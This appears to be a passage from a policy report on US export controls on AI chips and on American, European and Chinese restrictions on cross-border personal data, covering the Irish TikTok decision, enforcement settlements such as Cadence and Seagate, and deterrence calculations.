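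The controls' contribution to the gap between models is harder to estimate. American companies also spend more on data centres and might be ahead even without restrictions. Chinese developers trained many of their models on American chips bought lawfully, rented abroad or perhaps smuggled, so their results don't show what they could do without those chips. BIS also changed the rules during the period, tightening them in late 2023 and loosening them for some chips in January 2026.

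Nvidia's share of the Chinese market for AI chips is a misleading measure of the effect of American controls for a similar reason. The company's chief executive has said that its share has fallen to zero. The controls can't account for all of that fall, because Beijing has been pressing companies to replace Nvidia's products with Chinese ones. If China refuses to import a chip, its absence from the market isn't evidence that the United States could have kept it out.

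The effect of chip controls also depends on the developer's goal. The easiest goal is to match an ability of a model that an American company has already released, because the developer knows it is possible, the compute required falls every month, and the developer can train its own model on the released model's outputs. The controls can delay this, but the evidence so far points to delays of months.

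Serving a model to many people is more demanding, because ten times as many requests need about ten times as much computing power. Lin's remarks and ByteDance's scramble for Iluvatar chips suggest that Chinese companies feel the shortage most when serving models. They can get around part of the shortage by releasing their weights, as Moonshot planned to do with K3 on 27 July. A cloud company in Texas can then run the model for foreign customers on its own Nvidia chips, but Moonshot has no claim on that computing power and may earn nothing from it.

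The controls are more likely to keep a Chinese developer from taking the lead than from following a few months behind. A developer trying to reach a new ability first has to run many large experiments, most of which fail, before anyone knows which method works. It can't distil a model that doesn't exist yet or that a competitor hasn't released. Less compute means fewer experiments, and chips used to serve customers aren't available for research.

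## Restrictions on cross-border data and the routes around them

A developer that trains models needs continued access to compute, but a government or company that wants a database of medical records only has to get it once and can keep the copy. The European Union, the United States and China all restrict transfers of personal data abroad, but for different reasons and with slightly different definitions of a transfer.

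### Three definitions of a transfer

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since 2018, covers personal data in any quantity. A company may send this data outside the European Economic Area (the EU plus Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein) if the European Commission has found that the destination protects data adequately. Otherwise, the company usually relies on standard contractual clauses, in which the recipient promises to protect the data. Narrow exceptions also allow transfers, for example when the person concerned explicitly consents.

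A contract doesn't bind the recipient's government, which was the problem in two cases that the Austrian campaigner Max Schrems brought over Facebook's data transfers to the United States. Mondaq's *TikTok案之后，中企出海欧洲数据跨境合规如何破局？*, a guide for Chinese companies, recounts that in 2015 the EU's Court of Justice struck down Safe Harbor, an arrangement that more than 4,500 companies depended on. In the 2020 judgment known as Schrems II, the court struck down its replacement because American surveillance powers were too broad and Europeans had no effective remedy in court. The court upheld the standard contractual clauses, but exporters now have to assess the destination country's law, add protections where that law undermines the contract, and stop the transfer if the protections aren't enough.

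According to guidelines from the EU's privacy regulators, a transfer takes place when one company makes data available to a separate company outside the EEA, even if the data stays on a European server. If a Polish company's employee opens a customer file on a business trip to India, no transfer takes place because no second company is involved. If the company's Indian subsidiary opens the same file, that is a transfer because the subsidiary is a separate company.

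The US Justice Department's Data Security Program, in force since 8 April 2025, is aimed at the governments of six "countries of concern". Taft's *DOJ Data Security Program* lists these as China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela. The programme also concerns "covered persons", who include companies based in the six countries, companies at least half owned by those countries, and people who live mainly there. For most data, it applies only above a threshold, counted over 12 months.

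| Data about people in the United States | The rule applies above |
|---|---|
| Human genomes | 100 people |
| Other molecular data, such as protein measurements | 1,000 people |
| Fingerprints and other biometric identifiers | 1,000 people |
| Precise locations | 1,000 devices |
| Health or financial records | 10,000 people |
| Linked identifiers, such as a name with a device number | 100,000 people |

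There is no threshold for location data from listed government sites or for data that a seller markets as being about government staff. Above the thresholds, Americans may not sell covered persons data or license them access to it. They may hire a Chinese vendor, employ someone in China or accept a Chinese investment that gives access to the data, but only with security measures that should keep the covered person from reading the data in usable form. The National Law Review's *The DOJ Data Security Program* (2025) describes this as applying export-control concepts to data.

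China restricts exports of personal information and of "important data", a loose category of data that could harm national security or the economy if leaked. Since March 2024, most companies have needed no approval to send non-sensitive information about fewer than 100,000 people abroad in a calendar year. A company that sends such information about 100,000 to a million people must file a standard contract or obtain a certificate. It must pass a government security assessment to send information about more than a million people, sensitive information about 10,000 or more, or any important data. In September 2025, the authorities announced that they had penalised Dior's Shanghai company for sending customers' information to France without following any of these procedures.

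Mondaq notes that Chinese law also counts viewing data from abroad as an export, and the American definition of access includes the ability to view data. Data law therefore covers remote connections more simply than chip law does, since BIS controls rentals mainly through licences for the chips.

### Brokers and resale through third countries

Data brokers gather records about people from apps, shops and public registers and sell them. In 2023, researchers at Duke University bought records on active-duty American service members from US brokers for as little as 12 cents each, in some cases using a web domain that suggested a buyer in Asia. A year later, a Florida broker gave journalists a free sample of 3.6 billion location points from phones in Germany, which let them follow some of the phones in and out of American military bases.

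An American broker may no longer sell such data in bulk to a buyer in China. It can sell the data to an unrelated company in Singapore, but the contract must forbid the buyer from passing it on to a country of concern or a covered person. The broker must also report any known or suspected breach within 14 days. According to ExecutiveGov (2025), the Justice Department has published model contract wording, with advice on records and audits. The European standard clauses and the Chinese standard contract also restrict what a recipient may pass on.

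As with server smuggling, the weakness is that the buyer may lie. Customs officers can stop a server at the border, but a data broker has no comparable way to notice that its customer in Singapore has sent a file to Shanghai. Some sellers add invented people to each customer's copy so that a leaked copy can be traced to the customer who leaked it. This helps only if the copy surfaces, and an intelligence service has little reason to publish what it buys.

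The American thresholds leave another gap because they apply separately to each pair of American seller and foreign buyer. A Chinese company could collect the locations of 20,000 devices by buying 1,000 from each of 20 brokers. The rule forbids transactions meant to evade it, but each broker would see only its own sale. Unlike computing power rented from 20 operators, the brokers' files are easy to combine because they fit on one disk.

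### Staff abroad and changes of ownership

A company with employees in several countries can get data across borders through its own staff, without a broker. ByteDance, the Chinese company that developed TikTok, admitted in December 2022 that employees in China and the United States had improperly obtained data on journalists while trying to find out which of their colleagues were talking to the press. It dismissed four people. The company was protecting itself rather than working for a government, but a government could have asked the same employees for the same data.

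Regulators can't easily forbid all cross-border data access within a company, because multinationals would struggle to pay their employees. The American programme therefore exempts ordinary administrative dealings within a corporate group, such as payroll, and China exempts some transfers for managing staff. But people who have access to data for a permitted purpose can often copy it for other uses.

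A company may also change who owns it. The American programme automatically covers companies that are at least 50% owned by covered owners, so a Singaporean company is no longer automatically covered if its Chinese parent cuts its stake to 49%. The Attorney General can still designate the company by name if China controls it in some other way, but someone has to notice that control first. European law gives less weight to ownership. A French-owned company in Shanghai needs the same safeguards as a Chinese-owned one, because both are subject to Chinese law.

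Congress went further with TikTok. A 2024 law required ByteDance to give up control of the American service or see it banned, and in January 2026 a joint venture took it over, with ByteDance keeping 19.9%. The American government wanted this restructuring, so it would be odd to call it a route around the law. Whether it keeps data from ByteDance depends on who can still access the files, which can't be determined from the size of ByteDance's stake.

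### Anonymised and synthetic data

The GDPR doesn't apply to truly anonymous data, and neither does China's personal information law. A company may therefore remove the names from a dataset and send the rest abroad. But people are easy to recognise from what remains. In 2013, de Montjoye and colleagues studied the phone records of 1.5 million people and found that four points of place and time were enough to single out 95% of them, and someone who knows where a soldier lives and works already has two of those points.

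The EU and the United States treat de-identified data differently. In September 2025, the EU's Court of Justice held that data with coded names may be personal for the company that holds the key but not for a recipient that has no reasonable means of identifying anyone. This gives exporters a reason to code their data well, but also to argue that a foreign recipient couldn't break the code. The American thresholds apply even to anonymised or encrypted data. That is safer against a foreign intelligence service, which may have other databases to compare the records with, but it also covers some datasets that would be useless to such a service.

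Synthetic data are records of invented people, which a program generates to match the statistical patterns of real records. If the program works as intended, the data describe no real person and probably fall outside all three systems. But if the real records include few patients with a rare disease, the program may reproduce one patient's record almost exactly. The American rule covers a similar problem with AI models. In one of its examples, a chatbot can reveal the health records used to train it, so a company that sells covered persons access to the chatbot is selling them the data.

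Synthetic records may be enough for a developer that only wants to train a good medical model, in which case the restriction hardly constrains it. They are no use to a government that wants facts about real people, such as which general has cancer.

### The Irish decision against TikTok

TikTok has its European base in Dublin, so the Irish Data Protection Commission (DPC) supervises it for the whole EU. The DPC opened an inquiry into TikTok's data transfers to China on 14 September 2021, according to Mr Justice Rory Mulcahy's judgment of November 2025. European users' data were on servers in places such as Singapore and the United States, but staff in China could view the data remotely.

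The DPC completed its decision on 30 April 2025 and fined TikTok €530 million. Simmons & Simmons' *International data transfers* (2026) divides the sum into €485 million for the transfers and €45 million for failing to tell users about them properly. The DPC also ordered TikTok to suspend the transfers if it did not comply with the GDPR within six months.

The Irish Times' *TikTok fined 530m by Irish data protection watchdog* (2025) quotes a DPC statement that TikTok had "failed to verify, guarantee and demonstrate" sufficient protection. The decision didn't rest on evidence that the Chinese government had obtained anyone's data. This makes the rule much easier to enforce, because a regulator in Dublin can look for gaps in TikTok's own assessment of Chinese law but could hardly prove what an intelligence officer in Beijing had read.

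The DPC still depended on TikTok for the facts. TikTok had consistently said that it stored no European data in China, but near the end of the inquiry it reported that a limited amount had been on servers there, according to Duball in *Ireland's DPC finalizes TikTok decision with potential data transfer ban*. The DPC had by then spent more than three years on the case. It opened a separate inquiry into this storage in July 2025.

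TikTok appealed. Under Irish law, this automatically suspended its duty to pay but not the orders about the transfers, as Irish Legal News' *High Court* explains. TikTok therefore asked the High Court to suspend the orders too, claiming that obeying them would cost billions of euros. The judge, Mulcahy, weighed this against the privacy rights of TikTok's 159 million monthly users and granted a stay on 13 November 2025. The Supreme Court dismissed the DPC's appeal against the stay on 30 April 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Supreme Court dismissed Data Protection Commission appeal*, and RTÉ reported that the transfers could continue. Other companies may find a stay harder to get. Matheson's *Raising the Bar* reports that the court set a stricter test, which requires an applicant to show a strong case.

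The fine comes to about €3.30 per monthly user. If stopping the transfers would cost even €2 billion, nearly four times the fine, a company that considered only money would pay the fine and continue the transfers. TikTok had good reason to give the court a high estimate of the cost of stopping, but the order to stop was clearly the part of the decision that could change where the data went.

On 3 June 2026, the High Court upheld the findings that TikTok had broken the law. TikTok had argued that an exporter need only satisfy itself that the data are safe. Arthur Cox's *The TikTok Decision* (2026) reports the court's ruling that the exporter's assessment must be adequate and that a regulator may check whether it is. The DPC did not have to examine Chinese law independently, because a gap in TikTok's assessment was enough to establish the breach.

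TikTok also argued that no data reached China because its staff there only viewed it. According to Mondaq, the court replied that viewing data may load it into a local computer's memory for the processors to handle, and that the viewer can read and analyse it. This counts as processing under the GDPR, however briefly the computer holds the data.

But TikTok won on the remedy. The court cancelled the corrective orders and sent the question back to the DPC, because the DPC had refused to consider a third expert opinion on Chinese law and had not explained why Project Clover, TikTok's programme for coding and protecting European data, did not justify a different remedy. *Irish court tells regulator to reconsider TikTok's China data-transfer ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that TikTok may keep sending data while the DPC reconsiders. TikTok will also be able to appeal against any new orders, according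 to The Irish Times' *Data Protection Commission reconsidering TikTok data-transfer ban after court ruling* (2026).

The status of the fine is less clear. Stanciuc writes that the court left the €530 million in place. McCann FitzGerald's *DPC Annual Report 2025* states more precisely that the court upheld the DPC's power to impose fines but left the amount for a further judgment. Mulcahy delivered a judgment on the fines, *TikTok Technology Limited and Anor -v- Data Protection Commissioner* (2026), on 30 June.

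TikTok had evidently not paid by September 2026. The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay its latest Irish fine* (2026) put the Data Protection Commission's (DPC) fines at about €4.5 billion in total, of which companies and public bodies had paid barely €20 million, or 0.4%. A fine becomes payable only when a court confirms it, according to the DPC's *Fines* page. The largest fine the DPC had collected by April 2026 was €17 million, from Meta.

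Nearly five years after the inquiry began, a court had confirmed that TikTok's transfers broke the law, but TikTok could still make them. The law probably had some effect, though. TikTok has promised to spend €12 billion over ten years on Project Clover, which it would probably not have done without pressure from European regulators and politicians. The restriction may have reduced how much data staff in China can see without ending their access.

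### The first American cases

The American programme has had less time to produce cases. The Justice Department limited enforcement for the first 90 days and expected full compliance from 8 July 2025. Further duties, including due diligence, followed on 6 October, according to Warner Norcross + Judd's *Avoid the October Surprise* (2025). The department had apparently announced no penalty under the programme by the end of 2025, which is unsurprising because it must notify an accused company and consider any reply before imposing a civil penalty. The provision, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Penalty imposition* (2025), also lets the company go to a federal court.

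In the closest early case, in September 2025, the US government accused Apitor, a Chinese maker of toy robots, of letting another Chinese company collect children's precise locations through its app without their parents' consent. Apitor agreed to a $500,000 penalty, which the government suspended because Apitor couldn't pay. The government brought the case under an older children's privacy law that applies whatever country the data go to, so the case is weak evidence of how the new programme will work.

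### What governments can get without asking for a transfer

The GDPR and the American programme mainly regulate what companies may do with data. An intelligence service can buy data from a company, order the company to hand it over, receive it from an allied service or steal it.

American agencies have bought a good deal of data. The Defense Intelligence Agency told the Senate in January 2021 that it had bought phone location data and that its staff had searched the American portion five times in two and a half years. The National Security Agency acknowledged in letters that Senator Ron Wyden released in January 2024 that it bought records of Americans' internet traffic. The Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that the police generally need a warrant to make a phone company hand over a week of a customer's location records. Agencies have taken the view that the ruling doesn't apply to data they buy.

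Later oversight only partly changed the US government's use of commercial data. In 2023, the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security found that three of the department's agencies had used commercial location data without following their own privacy rules. The Director of National Intelligence issued a framework in May 2024 for handling such data, but it didn't require warrants. In April 2024, the House of Representatives voted 219 to 199 for a bill that would have banned many government purchases of such data, but the Senate never passed it.

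The American programme is therefore meant to keep China out of a market in which American agencies are customers. This is legally consistent, but it makes the restriction harder to enforce, because brokers keep collecting the data for their lawful buyers. Without those buyers, a Chinese front company would have nobody to buy the locations of soldiers' phones from.

Governments can obtain data stored abroad by compelling the companies that control it. The US CLOUD Act of 2018 lets American authorities, with the proper legal order, demand data that an American provider controls even if its servers are in Paris. When French senators asked a Microsoft executive in June 2025 whether he could guarantee that the company would never hand French data to the American government without French consent, he said he could not. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens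 to support intelligence work. The Chinese government clearly has this power, but how often it uses it on foreigners' data is hard to show, because a company that received such a request would have strong reasons to keep quiet.

Storing data domestically is therefore a weak defence against a government that has authority over the company storing it. The defence is stronger if a local company runs the servers and holds the only encryption keys, because a foreign parent company then has no readable data to hand over.

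Allied intelligence services can also exchange data that each would need legal authority to collect itself. After Edward Snowden's disclosures, the British tribunal that hears complaints about the intelligence services ruled in February 2015 that Britain's arrangements for receiving data from the National Security Agency had been unlawful until December 2014, because the public had not known the safeguards. By then the government had published enough about them to satisfy the tribunal, so the exchange continued. In 2021, the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Britain's own bulk interception had violated privacy rights, but it accepted Britain's rules for receiving foreign intelligence.

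Theft avoids transfer rules altogether. In 2015, the US Office of Personnel Management disclosed that hackers had stolen background-check records on 21.5 million people, including 5.6 million sets of fingerprints. American officials linked the hackers to China. The agency's director resigned and Congress investigated, but nothing could be done about the stolen fingerprints. In 2020, American prosecutors charged four members of the Chinese military with stealing data on about 145 million Americans from the credit agency Equifax. China denied involvement in both thefts. The Data Security Program would not have prevented either theft, except perhaps by making companies secure their data better.

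### The OECD declaration

On 14 December 2022, the EU and the 38 members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), most of them rich democracies, adopted a declaration on government access to personal data held by companies. Under the declaration, governments should have a legal basis and a legitimate aim for such access, get approval beforehand, limit how officials handle the data, be open about the rules, accept independent oversight and offer people redress. The declaration was partly meant to restore the trust that the two Schrems judgments had damaged.

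This is the clearest attempt at a collective norm on the subject, but it isn't a treaty and has no penalties, and China and Russia did not join. Its principles also suit compelled access better than they suit buying data or hacking. A judge can approve or refuse an order to a phone company, but a purchase may involve only an invoice, and an intelligence service that breaks into a foreign network makes no request to the company.

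In January 2025, President Trump removed three members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which reviews American surveillance, leaving it without enough members to act. This was an early test of whether the signatories would hold each other to the declaration, which includes independent oversight among its principles. The European Commission had relied partly on the board when it approved a new arrangement for data transfers to the United States in 2023. It kept the arrangement in place after the removals, and the United States faced no visible consequences. The EU's General Court rejected a challenge to the arrangement in September 2025, but it judged the facts as they stood in 2023. European governments may have decided that other American safeguards were sufficient, or that a breakdown in transatlantic data transfers would do them too much harm.

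The declaration resembles the shallow agreements that Downs and colleagues warned about. Most signatories already had similar laws, so their compliance would not show that the declaration had changed anything.

### Why one copy can be enough

A restriction on chips can fail partially. In the invented example, closing the rental route still left the actor with 80% of the compute it wanted. With data, a buyer who obtains one copy of a database has all of it and can make more copies at almost no cost, so the number of routes matters less than whether any of them works.

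Suppose that 50 companies each hold a copy of the same database, and that each has an independent 2% chance per year of letting it reach the restricted actor. The chance that at least one copy gets out is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%, in the first year and more than 99% over five years. If stricter rules halve the risk at every company, the chance falls to 39% in the first year but is still 92% over five. Halving the risk therefore mostly delays a leak, whereas halving the number of diverted chips would halve the supply from smuggling.

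Reducing the number of companies that hold the data helps as much as making each one safer. With ten companies instead of 50, and the same 2% annual risk at each, the chance of at least one breach in five years is about 64%. The GDPR's requirement to keep no more data than necessary may therefore protect data from foreign intelligence services better than its rules on transfers do, though that wasn't its purpose. The United States has no general federal law with such a requirement.

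Remedies also work differently for compute and data. An operator can cut off a forbidden customer's rented computing power immediately by closing its account. If the DPC persuades a court to stop TikTok's transfers, the order will protect the data of people who use TikTok afterwards, but it won't retrieve what someone in China may have copied in 2021. Five years of litigation therefore weakens a data restriction more than it weakens a fine for a continuing nuisance.

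The contrast is weaker for data that go out of date. A soldier's location in 2021 is little help in finding him now, so a government that wants to follow him needs new records every week. Cutting off that supply works much like cutting off rented compute. Bank balances and addresses stay useful somewhat longer, and a genome or a fingerprint stays useful for life. The American thresholds partly reflect this, since they are lowest for genomes, but they are the same for fingerprints and location data.

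Much of the text that language models learn from is on the public web, where a transfer rule does little to keep anyone from reading it. Developers can also carry data on hard drives to chips abroad or train on the outputs of another model. Restrictions on personal data might slow a company that wants hospital scans or recordings of private conversations, but they do little to stop one from training a general language model. A developer that has already trained on the scans can keep the model even if it later loses access to them, though it would still need chips to run it.

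## Legal penalties and whom they reach

In the cost model, the legal risk of a route is the chance of punishment multiplied by the penalty. Under American law, the government claims authority over almost everyone who handles an advanced chip, in any country, but it can punish far fewer people. The Chinese company that uses the chip is usually the hardest to punish.

### How American export law reaches foreigners

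US export controls still apply to American goods after they leave the country. Avellar and Grunewald quote the US government's phrase for this, "the law follows the goods". A company in Singapore that resells an American server to one in China therefore needs a licence, just as an American exporter would.

Many AI chips never enter the United States. TSMC makes the H100 in Taiwan, and a factory elsewhere in Asia can install it in a server and ship the server to Malaysia. The foreign direct product rule applies American controls to certain items made abroad if they are the direct product of specified American technology or software, or if they come from a factory whose main equipment is such a product. Advanced foundries depend on American machines and design software, so the rule covers nearly all advanced AI chips.

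The regulations usually don't apply to a foreign product if controlled American parts make up no more than 25% of its value. The November 2026 rule withdraws this "de minimis" exemption when the company re-exporting or transferring the product knows it will go to a restricted data centre. Morrison Foerster calls this a "see-through" provision. National Law Review adds that a foreign-made chip covered by the direct product rule stays covered when it is built into a foreign server. An H100 therefore remains subject to American law after a Taiwanese manufacturer puts it in a Taiwanese machine.

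BIS can fine a foreign company without the help of that company's government, but it may have trouble collecting. Courts generally refuse to enforce another country's penalties, so a company with no American assets or business can leave the fine unpaid. To imprison someone, the United States must first have them arrested, and it has no extradition treaty with China.

### What a seller has to know

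A company that ships an H100 to Shanghai without a licence can owe a civil penalty even if it made an honest mistake. In a 1993 case involving Iran Air, a federal appeals court accepted that the Commerce Department could punish export violations without proving that the exporter knew about them. A criminal conviction requires proof that the defendant acted wilfully.

Rules about a product's users and uses generally apply only if the seller has "knowledge" of a restricted user or use, including awareness that one is highly probable, as Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) notes. BIS can infer this awareness if the seller deliberately disregarded facts or tried to avoid learning them.

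BIS publishes a list of "red flags" for sellers. For example, the customer may be reluctant to discuss how it will use the product, offer cash for something buyers normally finance, refuse routine installation or give a freight company's address as the final destination. A seller who sees a red flag must ask questions, and must either resolve it or apply for a licence before going ahead. BIS's May 2025 guidance directed exporters' attention to data centres larger than 10 megawatts, National Law Review reports. An earlier rule on chips and memory added eight red flags to the list, according to Squire Patton Boggs.

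This standard is weak because a competent front company raises few red flags. It has a plausible website, pays by bank transfer and agrees to have the servers installed. The new licence requirement for Malaysia and four other countries partly solves the problem, because an unlicensed sale to a Malaysian company is now a violation whatever the seller knew about the company's customers.

BIS can also give companies this knowledge directly. WilmerHale describes a provision that lets the agency notify individual companies in writing that they need a licence for specified items or customers. The warning that suppliers must now give data centres also makes it hard for an operator to claim that it did not know about the limit on Chinese customers.

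### Who is liable in practice

The regulations forbid anyone to buy, store, use, finance or transport an item if they know that a violation has occurred in connection with it. A Chinese developer that knowingly trains a model on diverted servers therefore breaks American law, as the smuggler does. In practice, the penalties fall mostly on companies earlier in the supply chain.

Nvidia and the server builders are responsible for their own sales. According to Avellar and Grunewald, they aren't responsible for what distributors and resellers do afterwards unless they know the reseller intends to divert the chips. Resellers are liable for their own conduct, but many are small foreign companies with little to lose. Data-centre operators are now liable as well. They are easier to find than resellers because they have large buildings and need more chips every few years. Katten's *Commerce Department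 Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) warns that the rule may also affect those who finance foreign data centres. A bank in New York or London is much more exposed to American penalties than a start-up in Shanghai.

US penalties sometimes reach Chinese companies. The telecommunications company ZTE pleaded guilty in 2017 to sending American equipment to Iran and agreed to pay $892 million. The next year, BIS found that ZTE had lied about disciplining the employees involved and barred it from receiving American goods. ZTE announced within weeks that its main operations had stopped. It paid another $1 billion, put $400 million in escrow and replaced its board to have the ban lifted.

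ZTE gave in because it still bought American parts lawfully and couldn't make its products without them. A Chinese AI developer that cannot lawfully buy the best American chips has already lost much of what a ban on American supplies would take away. It may still depend on other American products, such as design software or cloud services, and its executives may want to travel to countries that would extradite them. But the threat of a ban weakens as the company replaces American suppliers.

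### Fines, prison and loss of supply

A person can get up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million for each wilful violation. BIS can impose civil fines without going to court. The maximum civil fine for each violation is twice the value of the transaction or a fixed amount, adjusted to $374,474 in January 2025, whichever is greater. For one of the $281,000 servers in the Earthmade case, the maximum would be about $562,000.

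BIS can also issue a denial order, which bars a company from dealing in goods subject to the regulations and bars others from supplying it with those goods. A temporary order lasts up to 180 days and BIS can renew it. After a criminal conviction, the agency can deny export privileges for up to ten years. A denial order might hurt a company that mainly sells servers more than almost any fine would.

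Adding a company to the Entity List has a similar effect, although it isn't formally a punishment. BIS needs only reasonable grounds to believe that the company is acting against American security or foreign policy interests. In the cost model, denial orders and listings belong mainly in R, the loss of reputation and future supply, even though the law imposes them.

### Three settlements

Cadence Design Systems, a California company that makes software and hardware for designing chips, pleaded guilty in 2025 to conspiring to violate export controls. Its Chinese customer, the National University of Defense Technology, had been on the Entity List since 2015 because of its work on supercomputers for nuclear weapons research. Cadence staff kept selling to it under the name of another organisation. According to prosecutors, the company's head of sales in China told colleagues to write the university's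 real name only in Chinese characters because the subject was "too sensitive". Cadence paid about $141 million in criminal and civil penalties, including forfeiture of the sales, which came to about $45 million.

In February 2026 Applied Materials, an American maker of chip manufacturing equipment, agreed to pay a fine of about $252 million. BIS alleged that in 2021 and 2022 it had sent machines worth about $126 million to SMIC, the Chinese foundry, without the necessary licences. The machines went from the United States to the company's Korean subsidiary for assembly and then to China. The fine was twice the value of the shipments, the most the law allowed, but less than 1% of the company's annual revenue of about $28 billion.

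BIS reached its largest settlement in 2023, with the hard-drive maker Seagate. After the United States extended the foreign direct product rule in 2020 to cover more goods sold to Huawei, two other drive makers stopped supplying Huawei, but Seagate kept selling to it. BIS alleged sales of about $1.1 billion and fined the company $300 million, payable over five years.

| Company | Restricted buyer | Sales | Total penalty | Penalty as a multiple of sales |
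|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cadence | National University of Defense Technology | $45 million | $141 million | 3.1 |
| Applied Materials | SMIC | $126 million | $252 million | 2.0 |
| Seagate | Huawei | $1.1 billion | $300 million | 0.27 |

The three buyers paid none of these penalties and received the products, although suppliers can withhold the updates and spare parts that design software and chipmaking machines need.

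### How likely punishment has to be

Suppose that for each dollar of forbidden sales, a seller makes 30 cents of profit and pays a two-dollar fine if caught. If the chance of punishment is p, the expected fine is 2p dollars. The sale stops being worthwhile when 2p exceeds 0.30, which happens when the chance of punishment is above 15%.

The chance of punishment needed to deter a sale depends on the seller's profit margin. Nvidia's gross margin is around 75%, so the chance would have to exceed 37.5%. For a server builder that keeps only 10% of the price, a 5% chance would be enough. Fines based on the value of a sale therefore deter low-margin resellers more easily than Nvidia, if the resellers have the money to pay them.

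Deterrence also depends on what the government does with the proceeds. At Cadence's ratio of penalty to sales, 3.1, a chance of punishment of just under 10% would deter a seller with a 30% margin. At Seagate's ratio of 0.27, even certain punishment wouldn't deter that seller, because the fine would be smaller than the profit. Seagate's own margin was evidently lower, since BIS said the fine was more than twice its estimate of the company's net profit on the sales. The fine would then have deterred Seagate if it had expected roughly a 50% chance of having to pay.

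Delay weakens penalties further. Cadence paid four years after the last of its unlawful sales and ten years after the first. If a seller discounts future money at 10% a year and expects to pay after five years, a $2 fine costs it $1.24 in today's money, and the chance of punishment needed to deter it rises from 15% to about 24%.

Nobody knows the real chance of being caught. The press estimate of chip smuggling, $1 billion in three months, allows only a crude comparison. At that rate, smuggling would have totaled $8 billion over 2024 and 2025. The shipments alleged in the Super Micro and Earthmade cases come to about $810 million, or 10% of that total. Counting everything the front company in the Super Micro case bought raises the share to 35%. The range includes 15%, so it doesn't settle whether fines of this size are enough. Both shares are likely too high, because the press estimate is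 probably low.

The average chance of getting caught may matter less than who is likely to be caught. A public company such as Applied Materials keeps records, has auditors and employs people who may report it, so it should be much more likely to get caught than a front company with two employees. It also has the money to pay a fine. The owner of a front company can let it go bankrupt, so he mainly has to fear prison. The Justice Department can threaten him with prison only if he lives in or visits a country that would hand him over.

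Finding violations also takes money, and Avellar and Grunewald describe BIS's budget as relatively small and its technology as outdated. Rewarding companies for reporting themselves is a cheaper way to find violations. Under a March 2026 Justice Department policy, prosecutors generally decline to charge a company that reports its own violation, cooperates fully and fixes the problem, unless there are aggravating circumstances. The German manufacturer Bosch received the first such decision from the department's national security division in June, according to Morrison Foerster's *DOJ National Security Division Issues First “Near-Miss” Non-Prosecution Agreement* (2026).

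Extreme Networks, an American maker of networking equipment, sold equipment and services to a Russian weapons manufacturer and disclosed this only when press coverage was imminent. Prosecutors agreed not to charge the company, but it had reported too late to get the full benefit of their self-disclosure policy. Legal 500's *Too Late For A Declination* (2026) puts the company's total penalties at about $2.02 million. The policy gives companies a good reason to confess early if they fear exposure, but much less reason if they are confident nobody will find out.

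### When avoidance becomes evasion

American export regulations separately forbid any action taken "with intent to evade" them. A company could therefore, in principle, break the law through a series of individually lawful steps if it took them to evade the regulations.

Some cases are easy to classify as avoidance or evasion. Nvidia's A800 was avoidance, because the company designed the chip to fall below the limits BIS had published and sold it openly. Cadence's staff engaged in evasion when they hid the name of a customer they knew was on the Entity List.

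The remote-access rule will produce harder cases. Suppose a Chinese company wants 600 B200s, and an operator rents it 300 in each of two data centres, below the limit of 334. If the operator secretly connects the two sites, they are linked data centres and the operator is over the limit. If the sites are separate, the arrangement seems to comply, even if the operator's emails show that it divided the contract only to avoid needing a licence. A prosecutor might call those emails proof of intent to evade. The operator could cite Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes, who wrote in a 1916 inheritance tax case that a person who stays on the safe side of a legal line is "none the worse legally" for having used all the room the law allows.

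The operator has the better argument if it conceals nothing, because BIS chose a numerical threshold and could have chosen a different one. Its case would be much weaker if the Chinese company rented the second group of chips through a shell company to hide that it was both customers. According to the rule's preamble, as quoted in National Law Review, the ownership checks are meant to stop companies from avoiding the rule "through corporate restructurings or spinoffs". A real sale of the business to new owners may still take it outside the rule, but a sale on paper that leaves the old parent in control should not.

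### The disputed reading of the 2023 rule

BIS claims that its 2023 rule already covered some rentals, so some that appeared to avoid the rule over three years could be violations. The claim depends on the rule's phrase "for an entity". Holland & Knight quotes BIS as saying that the licence requirement "is not, and has never been limited" to cases where a company from China or another listed country receives the chips. In BIS's reading, the rule also applies if such a company was the direct or indirect purchaser, or the exclusive or primary remote user of the data centre (more than 50% of total compute for a primary user).

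This test measures a customer's share of a data centre, whereas the November 2026 threshold measures the amount of compute. The two can produce opposite results, as these invented cases show.

| B200s in the data centre | B200s one Chinese company rents | 2023 rule, as BIS reads it | November 2026 threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 180 (90%) | Covered | Not reached |
| 1,000 | 600 (60%) | Covered | Exceeded |
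| 10,000 | 4,000 (40%) | Not covered | Exceeded |

The last customer has more than twenty times as much computing power as the first, so the 50% test is a poor guide to the danger a rental presents. It makes more sense as a way to identify data centres built for a particular Chinese company. It may be hard to apply even to those, because a customer that uses 60% of the chips in one quarter may use 40% in the next.

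Several law firms had understood the old rules differently. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) says that, before November 2026, US export controls did not bar data centres from providing remote access to places where the chips themselves would have needed a licence. It adds that BIS reaffirmed in 2014 its 2009 advice on computing services. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) says more cautiously that the earlier rules "arguably did not prevent" such access. Jones Day calls such access a gap that the new rule addresses.

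The wording of the 2023 rule gives the lawyers some support. National Law Review notes that the rule didn't expressly say that "for an entity" included delivering computing power as a service, and the phrase contains no percentage. In the same rule, BIS asked the public how it might deal with Chinese customers who used rented computing power to develop large AI models. The request suggests that BIS thought most rentals were still unregulated, though an agency can also ask how to improve a rule it already has.

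BIS has a reasonable argument. The 2009 advice covered computing services, not the shipment of controlled chips to a data centre on a restricted company's behalf. If a Chinese company arranges for an operator in Malaysia to buy 5,000 chips and then rents all of them for their whole working life, it is natural to say that the operator bought them "for" that company. The argument is weaker when an operator bought chips for the general market and one Chinese customer happened to grow past 50%.

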